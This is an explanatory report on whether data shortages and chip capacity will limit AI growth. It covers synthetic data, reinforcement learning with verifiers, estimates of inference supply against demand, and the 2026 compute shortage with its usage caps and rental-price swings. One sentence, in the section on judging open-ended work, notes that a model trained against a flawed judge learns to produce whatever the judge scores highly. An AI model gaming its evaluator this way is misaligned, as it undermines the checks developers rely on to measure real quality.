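Developers could also keep making models larger without adding text. In the loss formula, this shrinks the term for model size but not the term for data, so the gains eventually level off. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that, with 300 trillion tokens, these gains could equal those from up to another hundredfold increase in compute. That is about three years of progress at the recent rate, although it would take more compute than if new text were available.

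### Text written by models

Each of these methods enlarges the stock of text only once, while the amount of text needed doubles each year that compute quadruples. Developers can, however, make more synthetic data as they get more compute. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or about 36 trillion a year.

The main worry about synthetic data is model collapse. If developers train successive generations of models on earlier models' output, rare material can disappear and the text becomes more uniform and less realistic. Villalobos and colleagues describe experiments in which training on synthetic data brought diminishing or negative returns. Mixing synthetic data with human text and keeping it varied reduced the problem.

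Developers now use synthetic text on a much larger scale than in those early experiments. The K2 Team (2026), at a university in Abu Dhabi, generated about 10 trillion tokens of it to pre-train the six open models described in *K2-Horizon*. Four of the models shared a training set of 22 trillion tokens, of which synthetic text may have made up nearly half. The largest model, trained separately on 15 trillion tokens, came first or second on most tests of coding and multi-step tasks against four other open models released at about the same time, but did less well on expert-level science questions. These results are good evidence that large amounts of synthetic text don't inevitably ruin a model, but they don't show how the same model would have done with 10 trillion more tokens of human text.

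Developers also distinguish between text they generate on purpose and machine-written text they find online. DeepSeek filtered mass-produced and templated pages out of its web data, according to The Decoder.

Generating synthetic data takes compute. Epoch AI considered a company that wants to train a model with ten times the compute of its current one. The current model could write good enough text by reasoning step by step, but generating the training set would take about as much compute as the training itself, so total compute would double. For a company whose compute quadruples every year, that would be a one-time delay of six months. Epoch AI called the calculation speculative, and nobody had yet used the method to pre-train a frontier model. If it is roughly right, a company with enough chips can overcome a shortage of text, and data is no longer a separate limit on growth.

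### Learning from tasks with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning needs even less human text. A model attempts a task, a program called a verifier scores the result, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. People supply the task and a way to check the answer, and the model produces everything else. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model with only tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems and answers, from which the model generated trillions of tokens of attempts.

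The method works because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A developer can run tests on a program, or check the answer to a mathematics problem against the known solution. DeepMind used the same principle for AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Simulating the games took about 100 times as much compute as training the model on them.

Developers have since extended the method to longer tasks. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes generating training examples on a large scale and letting the model practise in real and simulated environments. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, Moonshot ran 51 million sandboxes for the later Kimi K3. A sandbox is an isolated virtual computer in which a model can act without affecting anything outside. The K2 Team trained separate versions of its largest model for search,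 office work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions, and then merged them.

What a model can learn from its own attempts may be limited, because it can only practise solutions that it sometimes finds. In 2025, Epoch AI pointed to early evidence that training on a larger model's output can teach abilities that reinforcement learning alone does not. If this limit exists, pre-training on broad data would still matter, because it determines what the model can try.

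### What is scarce now

Good tasks and reliable ways to check the answers are probably scarcer than text. Epoch AI expected hard problems with easily checked solutions to become especially valuable, since a developer can turn each one into a lot of training data. It also expected higher demand for knowledge that the web covers poorly, such as code in less common programming languages, and for examples of good style and tone. Developers can generate some tasks automatically, as the K2 Team did for coding, but this works less well when only an expert can tell whether the answer is right.

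Little is known about what companies pay for training data. Cunningham and colleagues list the share of research spending that goes to data among the biggest unknowns about AI progress. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues noted that leading companies spent far more on compute than on data, and expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, so a reversal would require an enormous market for data. But spending is an imperfect guide to whether data are the bottleneck, because some data take years to collect at any price.

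Data may be less of a constraint if better algorithms make the existing text go further. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Ho and colleagues argue that most algorithmic progress is "data-augmenting", meaning that it has the same effect as having more data. If all of the threefold annual gain in efficiency took this form, each token would be as useful as three were a year earlier. Fourfold growth in compute requires only twice as much text, so data would become less scarce every year. But Villalobos and colleagues, who include Ho, wrote that they did not know precisely how much of the gain came from using less data. Such estimates also mostly measure how well models predict text, which may be a poor guide to skills that are rare in the text.

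Cunningham and colleagues also describe a scenario in which AI advances very quickly at mathematics, coding and improving algorithms, where results are easy to check, while a lack of data slows its progress at other work. They call the fast-improving capabilities narrow and the others broad. Progress on narrow capabilities might be enough to speed up AI research, even if most of the economy benefited much less. It might also eventually lead to progress on broad capabilities.

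How far it extends to other tasks depends partly on whether models can judge work that has no single right answer. Epoch AI argued in 2024 that reviewing a research paper or a story is usually easier than writing one, and that language models could do much of the reviewing. The K2 Team used verifiers for office work, which suggests that developers can already score some tasks outside mathematics and coding. But if the judge makes mistakes, extra compute eventually stops improving the data, because the model learns to produce whatever the judge scores highly.

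A shortage of data therefore looks less likely to slow the overall growth of AI training than forecasts of exhaustion suggested, at least until 2030. The outlook is worse for fields that depend on data from physical experiments. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, relied on a database of structures that scientists had already determined by experiment. Extending that success to other molecules will take similar databases. More chips can help researchers choose which experiments to run, but researchers will still need specialist equipment and skills to run them.

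## Can the world's chips serve the demand for AI?

People can use a finished model only if there are enough chips to run it. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) estimated how much text the newest chips could produce and compared this with how much users seemed to want. The result depends heavily on prompt length, because the same chips can produce 40 times as much text in reply to short prompts as in reply to very long ones.

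Epoch AI considered a hypothetical in which all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 were running the same model. These 3.4 million chips, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, had about 40% of the world's AI computing power. The model was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, then the most capable model that anyone could download, so its design is public. It has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token.

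### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A model answers a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chips process the prompt, which includes the user's question and any documents and earlier conversation. They store intermediate results for every token in a "KV cache" so that they don't have to reprocess the prompt for each token of the answer. In the second, called decoding, they generate the answer one token at a time and add each token's results to the cache.

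The speed of each stage depends on how fast the chips can do arithmetic and how fast they can move numbers out of memory (their memory bandwidth). During prefill, the chips have the whole prompt from the start, so they can load a parameter once and apply it to thousands of tokens. Loading takes little time, so arithmetic limits the speed. During decoding, each token depends on the one before it. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that the chips have to read both the model's parameters and the whole KV cache to write a single token. They do little arithmetic with this data, so memory bandwidth limits the speed.

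Decoding for one user at a time would leave most of the chips' arithmetic power idle. AI companies therefore serve many users at once, which is called batching. The chips load the parameters and use them to write the next token for everyone in the batch. But each user has a separate KV cache, so the time spent reading caches grows with every user added.

### One rack, step by step

Epoch AI's worked example is a GB200 rack, in which 72 chips act as one machine. The rack can read 576 terabytes per second from memory. It serves B users at once, each sending 8,000 tokens and receiving 1,000.

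At half a byte each, the parameters take up 500 gigabytes, which the rack can read in 0.87 milliseconds. It has to read them once per token, so writing 1,000 tokens per user takes 868 milliseconds of reading, whatever the batch size. Reading the KV caches adds 0.5 milliseconds per user. The arithmetic takes about 1 millisecond per user for the prompt and 0.5 for the answer.

The rack can do both kinds of work at the same time. While it reads memory to write one batch's answers, it can use its spare arithmetic power on the next batch's prompts. The time for a full cycle is therefore the longer of the total arithmetic time and the total memory time:

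cycle time = max(1.5B, 869 + 0.5B) milliseconds

The extra millisecond in the second term comes from reading the parameters once during prefill. The rack's output is 1,000 × B tokens divided by the cycle time.

| Users in the batch | Cycle time | Output of the rack (tokens per second) | Speed for each user (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 seconds | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 869 | 1.3 seconds | 667,000 | 770 |
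| 2,000 | 3 seconds | 667,000 | 330 |

Below 869 users, memory is the limit, and adding users raises total output a great deal while slowing each of them only slightly. Beyond that point the limit is arithmetic, so more users slow everyone down without producing any more text.

Most large providers probably also use speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Each correct prediction saves the large model from reading its parameters from memory again. This can triple decoding speed when memory bandwidth is the limit, but it doesn't help when arithmetic is the limit.

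Epoch AI's fuller version of this calculation gives slightly more than 600,000 tokens a second for the rack. Real racks are slower, because chips wait for one another and software adds delays. To correct for this, Epoch AI compared its predictions with 111 test runs from a public SemiAnalysis benchmark of Kimi K2.5, an earlier model that appears to have the same design. The predictions were five times too high on average, though the error was smaller for the fastest set-ups. They matched the test runs best when Epoch AI assumed that chips reach 65% of their advertised arithmetic speed and 30% of their memory bandwidth, with a further delay of 5 milliseconds per token. These corrections lower the estimate for the rack to about 400,000 tokens a second. It is still an extrapolation, since the fastest test runs used much less than a full rack.

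Nvidia had sold enough GB200 chips for 27,000 racks, which together could generate about 11 billion tokens a second. There were enough GB300 chips for another 21,000 racks, each with 1.5 times the arithmetic speed of a GB200 rack, bringing the total to roughly 20 billion. Epoch AI repeated the calculation for longer prompts. The last column of the table below adds the input tokens that the chips would process at the same time.

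| Request | Input and output tokens | Output per second | Input and output per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion |
| Medium | 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion |
| Long | 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 65 billion |

Longer prompts reduce output so sharply because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones. For a model like Kimi K2.6, the arithmetic for these comparisons grows with the square of the prompt's length.

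### Why agents use so many tokens

Most chat requests are short. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, the average request had about 6,000 input tokens and 800 output tokens. Agents are the main reason to expect longer requests. An agent carries out a task in steps, such as opening a file, editing it and running a test. After each step, the software calls the model again and sends it everything that has happened so far.

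One task can take dozens to hundreds of these calls, according to NVIDIA. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* describes a sample of 500 coding sessions with 18,997 prompts, or about 38 per session. The sessions in that benchmark grow to more than 100,000 tokens.

Suppose that a session has 38 calls and its text grows steadily from almost nothing to 100,000 tokens. The average call then has about 50,000 input tokens, and the session has 1.9 million in total, even though its text is only 100,000 tokens long. The session's total is nearly 300 times the number of input tokens in the average OpenRouter request. In *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, an article for Nvidia, Koparkar (2026) cites a lower ratio from OpenRouter, that agent workloads use 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request.

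In this example, only about 5% of the input is new. The chips don't have to process the rest again if the KV cache from the previous call is still in memory. But the cache takes up memory, and the chips have to read it again for every token they write.

Epoch AI's estimate leaves out this saving because it treats each request as a single exchange in which the chips process the whole prompt from scratch. Processing the prompt takes most of the arithmetic in a long request, so 500 million tokens a second is probably too low for real agent sessions. SemiAnalysis has since added recorded agent sessions to its benchmark because fixed-length prompts were a poor match for this kind of work.

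### How much text do users want?

Nobody publishes a figure for the world's demand for AI, so Epoch AI used several substitutes. Google probably produces the most tokens, because of the summaries in its search results. It had reported processing 1.2 billion tokens a second, very likely including input. If there are eight input tokens for each output token, Google would be producing about 130 million output tokens a second, far fewer than the Blackwell chips could produce even for long requests. The newsletter Exponential View estimated the total for all providers at 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second.

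Epoch AI also estimated that the world's software engineers who use AI daily would want between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second if they used it as heavily as people at Meta or Apple. The low figure is based on Meta, whose 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about 1 million output tokens each per day if there were 25 input tokens for each output token. The high figure is based on Apple, which reportedly let some engineers spend up to $300 a day, enough to buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. Both figures assume 14 million daily users, because the world has roughly 30 million software engineers and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI daily.

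The upper figure is far above actual use, since it assumes millions of engineers spend an allowance that only some Apple engineers had. Epoch AI also spread the demand evenly over the day, but companies need enough chips for the busiest hours.

Google's traffic and the worldwide total had both grown about tenfold in a year. Use inside AI companies has grown even faster. Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about once a month. At that pace, use would grow 4,096-fold in a year, so the pace can't last long.

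### When would demand overtake supply?

Epoch AI expected the capacity to serve a model of fixed size to grow about 3.4-fold a year, the rate at which the chips' total arithmetic speed was growing. Memory bandwidth was growing faster, at about 4.1-fold. If demand grows tenfold a year, the gap between the two narrows by a factor of 10/3.4, or about 2.9, every year. The time until they meet is:

years = ln(supply / demand) / ln(10 / 3.4)

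For long requests, supply is 500 million tokens a second, which is 2.5 times the low estimate of demand, 200 million. By the formula, demand catches up with supply in about ten months (0.85 years), when both reach 1.4 billion. The high estimate of demand, 4 billion, is already eight times the supply.

Later evidence suggests that supply is growing faster than Epoch AI assumed. Epoch AI researcher Jason Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) that capacity for agent work had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power had grown only 2.6-fold. The 4.6-fold figure comes from an index in Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), which compares chips by their memory and their communication with one another as well as their arithmetic. Agent work relies heavily on memory and communication, which have improved more than arithmetic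 in newer chips.

| Requests | Supply per second | Demand per second | Meet if supply grows 3.4-fold a year | Meet if supply grows 4.6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 500 million | 200 million | 10 months | 14 months |
| Long | 500 million | 4 billion | Already passed | Already passed |
| Medium | 6 billion | 200 million | 3.2 years | 4.4 years |
| Medium | 6 billion | 4 billion | 5 months | 6 months |

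The faster growth in supply delays the first crossing by only four months. Assuming long rather than medium requests, or using one estimate of demand rather than the other, makes a bigger difference.

The estimates also have different dates, since the supply figure counts chips sold by the end of 2025 and the demand figures are from spring 2026. If capacity had kept growing 3.4-fold a year, it would have reached about 830 million by the end of May, and demand, on the low estimate, would take another 16 months to catch up. But new chips take weeks or months to install, so catching up would probably take between ten and 16 months.

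### Input and output tokens

A more serious problem with the ten-month figure is that the estimates of engineers' demand assume 25 input tokens for each output token, while the supply figure for long requests assumes 128. If Meta's 60 trillion tokens came from requests that long, far fewer of them would be output, and the low estimate would fall from 200 million to about 30 million a second. The high estimate of worldwide demand would fall from 4 billion to about 1.1 billion a second, because at the prices Epoch AI seems to have used for Kimi K2.6, $300 buys about 7 million output tokens in long requests instead of 25 million.

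If supply and demand are calculated with the same mix of tokens, demand for long requests is between a seventeenth of supply and just over twice supply. At the low estimate, demand would take 2.6 years to catch up with supply if supply grows 3.4-fold a year, or 3.6 years if it grows 4.6-fold.

Worldwide, the spare capacity is even larger. If Exponential View's figure of 5 billion tokens a second includes input, as Google's very likely does, it should be compared with all the tokens the chips can process, both input and output. That total is 65 billion tokens a second for long requests and 180 billion for short ones, or 13 to 36 times the demand. At Epoch AI's growth rates, closing that gap would take two and a half to three and a half years.

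Yet by May 2026 Anthropic had already cut customers' quotas at busy hours. A company can run short of chips while the world has some to spare, because most of the world's chips belong to other companies or are used for other work. Comparing worldwide supply and demand is therefore a poor way to predict when any one company's customers will notice a shortage.

Two other omissions roughly cancel out. Epoch AI assumed that every Blackwell chip serves users, although companies also need chips for research, and it left out the other 60% of the world's AI computing power. Anthropic spent about 40% of its compute budget on inference in 2025. If the whole industry did the same, and older chips served users as efficiently as Blackwell chips do, the capacity to serve users would be close to Epoch AI's figure.

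### One model standing in for all

Leading commercial models probably cost more to run than Kimi K2.6. OpenAI charged 7.5 times as much per output token for GPT-5.5 as Moonshot charged for Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guessed that half of OpenAI's price was profit, while Moonshot charged little more than its costs. That would make a GPT-5.5 token 3.75 times as expensive to produce. If all users wanted a model like GPT-5.5, the Blackwell chips could generate only about 130 million tokens a second for long requests and 1.6 billion for medium ones. But models smaller than Kimi K2.6 probably handle much of the real traffic, including Google's search summaries.

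Models also differ in how much long prompts slow them down. In September 2026, Epoch AI measured how long users wait for the first token of an answer. The wait grew with the square of the prompt's length for GPT-5.6, but almost in proportion to the length for Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. The steep fall in output from medium to long requests may therefore be much smaller for some leading models.

The output of a given chip can also rise. Nvidia's GB300 systems became 2.77 times as fast on one reasoning benchmark in the six months after their first results, almost entirely because of better software, according to an analyst quoted by the software company Nutanix. Epoch AI's forecast of 3.4-fold growth leaves out such gains. A one-time software improvement of that size across all the chips would delay any of the crossings by about 11 months. Koparkar reports that Nvidia's next generation, Vera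 Rubin, does up to 30 times as much agent work per megawatt as the GB300. That is Nvidia's own best case, but even a much smaller gain would matter if electricity limits how many chips companies can run.

### Prices and smaller models

Demand for tokens depends on their price, and prices were changing while use grew tenfold. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o was four to six times cheaper than GPT-4 at launch. Some people must have used more because it cost less, so demand at constant prices has probably grown more slowly. The date when demand catches up with supply is very sensitive to this growth rate. If demand grew only fivefold a year, then under the low estimate for long requests it would take 2.4 years to catch up with supply growing 3.4-fold a year, and 11 years if supply grew 4.6-fold.

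As demand for AI approaches the capacity of the world's chips, providers have to raise prices, restrict use or move people to smaller models. Epoch AI expected the largest models to be used mainly for work that justifies a high price, such as coding, while everyday users shifted to smaller ones. These users might lose little, because small models quickly match what large ones could do earlier.

Smaller models could keep supply and demand in balance for a long time. Suppose that the compute needed to run a model of a given quality falls threefold a year, the rate of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues use for training. Tenfold yearly growth in tokens would then require only 3.3-fold growth in capacity, almost exactly what Epoch AI expected. But users get this saving only if they stay at the same quality, and those who always want the best available model have the agents that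 send the longest requests.

The number of AI agents that the world's chips can run depends heavily on the model. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), a later Epoch AI report, estimates how many agents could run at once on the chips that projected memory supply allows from 2025 through 2027. Running day and night, agents using the most capable models could work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, could work as many hours as about 8 billion full-time employees.

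Li and Bye also considered whether companies might build too much. If a fifth of this compute served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. Yet even if the leading developers' revenue kept growing fivefold a year, it would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. On these figures, the shortage that Epoch AI expected in May could become a surplus within two years, unless lower prices or more capable agents greatly increase demand.

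## What did the computing shortage of 2026 do to users?

In early 2026 the world's newest chips could probably have produced more text than people wanted, but several companies still ran short of computing capacity. For most of their customers, the shortage meant rationing, in which companies limit use through caps, queues, slower service or restricted sign-up instead of raising prices.

### Caps, outages and closures in spring

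Anthropic's sales grew faster than its supply of chips. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $14 billion in February and more than $30 billion in April, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*, which summarises reporting by the Wall Street Journal. Outages became frequent from mid-February. In the 90 days to 8 April, the API that lets other companies' software use Anthropic's Claude model worked 98.95% of the time, compared with the 99.99% that established cloud providers usually manage. That meant almost 23 hours of failures instead of 13 minutes. Some business customers left, including the software company Retool, whose founder preferred Anthropic's model but moved to OpenAI because Claude kept going down.

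Anthropic caps how much subscribers can use Claude in a five-hour period, and in late March it told them that they would reach the cap sooner at busy times. Scientific American reported that some of the heaviest users reached it in 20 minutes. *Anthropic's Capacity Crisis* (LongYield, 2026) gives the busy period as 8 a.m. to 2 p.m. Eastern time on weekdays. Anthropic temporarily doubled allowances at quieter times to spread the load. It also stopped outside tools such as OpenClaw from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions.

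OpenAI had more chips but made cuts too. It said it would close Sora, its video generator, partly to free computing power for coding and business products. The app and website were to close on 26 April and the API in September. In early April OpenAI also began charging business users of Codex, its coding agent, by the token rather than by the message. It changed its cheaper Plus plan to favour many short sessions over a few long ones, and added a $100 plan for heavier use. Traffic through OpenAI's API had grown from 6 billion tokens a minute in October to 15 billion by the end of March.

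GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, sells an AI coding assistant called Copilot. It announced new limits on 10 April, and on 20 April it paused new sign-ups for the Student, Pro and Pro+ plans (GitHub, 2026). The free plan stayed open. GitHub also removed Anthropic's Opus models from the Pro plan and offered refunds to anyone who wanted to leave.

GitHub's pause is weaker evidence of a chip shortage than Anthropic's outages. GitHub said that agents had strained its infrastructure, but also that a handful of requests now commonly cost more than a customer's monthly fee. It would therefore lose money on its heaviest users even if it had plenty of chips.

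### How the limits ended

Anthropic relaxed its limits on 6 May (date from Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX*, 2026), when it announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it would rent all of the Colossus 1 data centre. It doubled the five-hour limits for its coding agent, Claude Code, on paid plans and raised API limits for its Opus models. It also ended the peak-hour reductions on its Pro and Max plans after about six weeks.

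The chips were already installed, so Anthropic expected to have access to them within a month. They belonged to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also develops the Grok models. SpaceX rented out the site after signal delays and mismatched chips made it hard to connect to its other data centres, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic's other deals were larger but slower. Amazon was to supply nearly a gigawatt by the end of 2026, and a 5-gigawatt agreement with Google and Broadcom would start to deliver only in 2027.

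On 1 June, GitHub moved every Copilot plan to usage-based billing, which gives customers a monthly allowance of credits and charges paying customers for anything beyond it. It began reopening sign-ups on 17 June, eight weeks after pausing them, according to GitHub's *Copilot individual plan sign-ups are reopening* (2026).

The shortage continued after these limits ended. Anthropic still lacked the capacity to keep Fable 5 in its flat-rate plans after June, and it kept signing deals with SpaceX until October. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts the total value of the SpaceX deals at up to $120.5 billion through 2029.

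### Serving customers or doing research

A developer short of chips can limit use, make new customers wait or pay more for extra capacity, as an analyst explains in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. The developer can also take chips away from its own researchers.

Suppose a company uses 60 of every 100 chips for research and training and 40 to serve customers, which is roughly how Anthropic divided its compute spending in 2025. If customers' use grows by half and the company gets no new chips, serving them takes 60 chips and leaves 40 for research and training, a cut of a third. If use grows to two and a half times its original level, serving customers takes all 100 chips.

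Anthropic's annualized revenue more than tripled between the end of 2025 and April. If its customers' need for compute had grown in proportion, Anthropic could not have served them with the chips it had in December, even if it had stopped all research. This is only a rough guide, since Anthropic was adding chips throughout and revenue can grow faster than computing needs. But it suggests that Anthropic couldn't have avoided the limits just by postponing some experiments.

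Cutting research also hurts a company, because customers pay for the chips but will leave if a competitor's next model is better. Shifting work to different hours requires less sacrifice. Lennart Heim, the compute specialist interviewed by Scientific American, points out that training runs continuously while customers' use peaks during the day, so a company that persuades people to work at quieter times can serve them without buying more chips or shrinking its training runs.

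OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told the Wall Street Journal that she spent much of her time looking for computing capacity that would be available soon, and that the company was making difficult decisions about which projects to shelve because it lacked the resources. Her statement is good evidence that the shortage affected OpenAI's own plans as well as its customers, but much weaker evidence that it delayed the company's next models, because the shelved projects could have been products like Sora.

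In December Musk said that SpaceX urgently wanted to rent chips from others to run Grok for users, so that all the Colossus 2 capacity it hadn't rented out could go to training. Serving users is easier to move elsewhere than training because a single rack can run a large model, while the largest training runs need many thousands of closely connected chips.

In spring 2026 Anthropic's customers bore much of the shortage through caps and outages, but by autumn the company was bearing more of it through higher costs. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute, about half its total bill for compute and infrastructure. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, quotes the company's statement to investors that such compute "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its long contracts. Compute cost 58 cents per dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents in the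 previous quarter. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on short-term compute and on $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations.

### Why companies capped use before raising prices

A subscriber on a flat monthly plan pays nothing extra for one more request, so raising the fee gives those who stay no new reason to limit their use, and it might drive away light users. A cap directly affects the heaviest users, who cost the provider far more than light users do. Heim contrasts this difference in cost with older internet services such as email.

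Companies also didn't want to lose customers to competitors. Customers who leave over a price rise may not return, whereas a usage limit is easy to remove when more chips arrive. Heim expects prices to ration compute eventually, but thought in spring that companies preferred limits so that everyone could still use their products. Axios explains that developers have to buy capacity before they know how many customers they will have, so they can overestimate demand as easily as underestimate it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, although its own commitments last for years.

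A cap on use can amount to a price rise. If a company halves the use that a $20 plan allows, anyone who used the full allowance now pays twice as much per token. Open price rises were also under discussion. *Changes to GitHub Copilot Individual plans* (Willison, 2026) mentions a brief controversy in April over whether Claude Code would cost $100 a month, which ended without the change for the time being. By then, OpenAI and GitHub had announced or introduced charges based on tokens. Within a few months, companies had partly replaced caps on heavy use with charges for it, mostly for people who ran coding agents.

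### The price of renting a chip

The rental market for AI chips has several kinds of price, and they can move in different directions.

Spot and on-demand prices are for chips rented by the hour without a long commitment. On-demand providers usually change their prices only occasionally, so a shortage may first appear as a lack of available chips. Contracts of three months to about three years cover more of the market, but buyers and sellers negotiate them privately. The largest AI developers sign four- or five-year contracts for clusters that often have 24,000 chips or more. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes these differences and tracks one-year contracts by surveying more than 100 companies in the market.

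The price of renting an Nvidia H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Before late 2025, most people in the industry had expected the H100 and other older chips to become much cheaper as Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, arrived. Customers took most of the remaining spare capacity in January and February. By March, they had booked everything due to open before August or September. Higher memory prices had also made new servers so expensive that some operators postponed or abandoned projects, which reduced supply further.

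Spot prices rose even faster. The index company Ornn put the price of renting a Blackwell chip at $4.08 an hour in April, up from $2.75 two months earlier. CoreWeave had raised prices by more than 20% near the end of 2025 and now required smaller customers to sign for three years instead of one.

Chip rental prices rose again in autumn. A chart in *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post about SpaceX's rental business, shows that the rent for a B200, a Blackwell chip, increased 48% from late August to late November. Anthropic's token prices fell 49% over the same period, so the higher rents didn't raise what its users paid per token. Better software and newer models probably helped lower token prices, but Anthropic's third-quarter results suggest that the company also absorbed some of the extra cost.

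By then some prices had begun to fall. Ornn's index for the B300, a newer Blackwell chip, had dropped 24% from its mid-October peak. Since early November, Ornn's H200 index had dropped 16% and its B200 index about 9%. But in the week to 28 November, the B200's rental price rose 4.7% to $9.52 an hour while the B300's fell 5.7% to $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The older H100 and H200 also became more expensive that week.

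Contract rents for the B300 and GB300 fell too. SemiAnalysis found that they dropped 10% in November, the first monthly fall on record for most of these contracts. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reported the figure in *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗* ("Prices of Nvidia's top GPUs fall month-on-month for the first time. Has demand collapsed?", 2026).

| Chip and type of price | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
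| H100, one-year contract | October 2025 to March 2026 | $1.70 to $2.35 an hour |
| Blackwell, spot | Two months to April 2026 | $2.75 to $4.08 an hour |
| B200, rental index | Late August to late November 2026 | Up 48% |
| B300, rental index | Mid-October to late November 2026 | Down 24% |
| B300 and GB300, contracts | November 2026 | Down 10% |
| Blackwell, SpaceX's asking price for small clusters | November 2026 | From $15–15.50 to $10–12 an hour |

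Comparing rows can be misleading. The $2.35 in March was for an older chip, the H100, on a one-year contract, while the $9.52 in November was for the much faster B200 at a different kind of price. It is safer to compare the November price with April's $4.08 for a Blackwell chip. If the April price was also for a B200, rents more than doubled, even after the autumn decline.

### Why did prices fall in November?

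Some investors saw the fall in rental rates as the start of a glut. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes "a sudden overhang of supply" in the weeks before its publication. SpaceX cut its prices by 20% to 35%, which brought the rate for small clusters down to about what Anthropic and Google already paid for large ones. This removed the premium that small customers had been paying because chips were scarce.

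Anthropic had also reportedly decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s. SpaceX was offering them to new tenants for early 2027 at around $5 an hour, 23% below the market price. It would have had little reason to accept such a low price months in advance if it expected rents to keep rising. Supply was also growing, with JPMorgan estimating in June that AI chip shipments would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027.

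SemiAnalysis instead attributes the fall in prices to new supply, with demand as strong as before. For most of 2026, large AI developers and cloud companies had tied up almost all new chips in contracts of up to five years. The market for rentals of less than three years had so few deals that its prices were unreliable. New capacity was now reaching that market from three sources. Nvidia was working with smaller cloud companies to open more than 600 megawatts, mostly for contracts of one to three years. SpaceX was building up to 3 gigawatts and planned to offer short rentals. New US export rules had also left about 300 megawatts, previously rented to foreign customers, in need of new tenants.

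Musk said in late November that prices were falling for groups of about 5,000 chips or fewer, but that some large, tightly connected clusters were becoming significantly more expensive. SpaceX's average rent per chip was still rising, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). Musk has an interest in high rents, and outsiders can't easily check privately negotiated prices. His search for extra chips is better evidence of scarcity, because he was offering to pay for them. He would accept only GB300s that were already running, which suggests that chips available immediately were much harder to find than chips promised for 2027.

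The unrenewed lease is weak evidence about demand. H200s are older chips, and Anthropic had told investors it planned to replace costly short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as it became available. Giving up the H200s fits that plan even if its total compute use keeps growing.

The larger leases will be a better test. Anthropic was due to pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month from December, but either company could cancel on 90 days' notice after an initial period ending in early 2027. Anthropic executives told analysts in November that the lease would not continue past mid-2027. Musk replied that Anthropic had told him it would very probably keep renting and wanted far more computing capacity, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026). He said Google, which pays SpaceX $920 million a month, also wanted more.

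New supply explains the November prices better than weak demand does. A fall of 10% in a month is small after such a large rise, and several older chips became more expensive again at the end of November. But the new capacity could still lead to a glut in 2027 if it meets the demand that had built up and then exceeds it. SemiAnalysis told clients in November that it saw signs of a wider cooling in prices, then said in December that demand remained healthy. A sustained fall in the price of large clusters on long contracts would be stronger evidence of a glut than the November figures.

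Lower rents could also reduce future supply. Many of Anthropic's contracts for new capacity depend on the supplier securing finance, buildings or permits. Cape Fear Advisors counts $213.8 billion of commitments that either have such conditions or can be cancelled by a party, nearly all of it due after September 2027. If falling rents make lenders more cautious, some of these data centres may open late or not at all.

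### Who waited longest

Large developers could escape the worst of the shortage by paying for more computing capacity. Anthropic's subscribers recovered their peak-hour allowances in about six weeks because Anthropic could afford a data centre that another company had already built. Despite caps and outages, its quarterly revenue rose from $4.7 billion at the start of the year to $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $17.0 billion in the third.

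Sora users lost the product altogether. Programmers who wanted a paid Copilot plan waited at least eight weeks, and heavy use would then cost them more.

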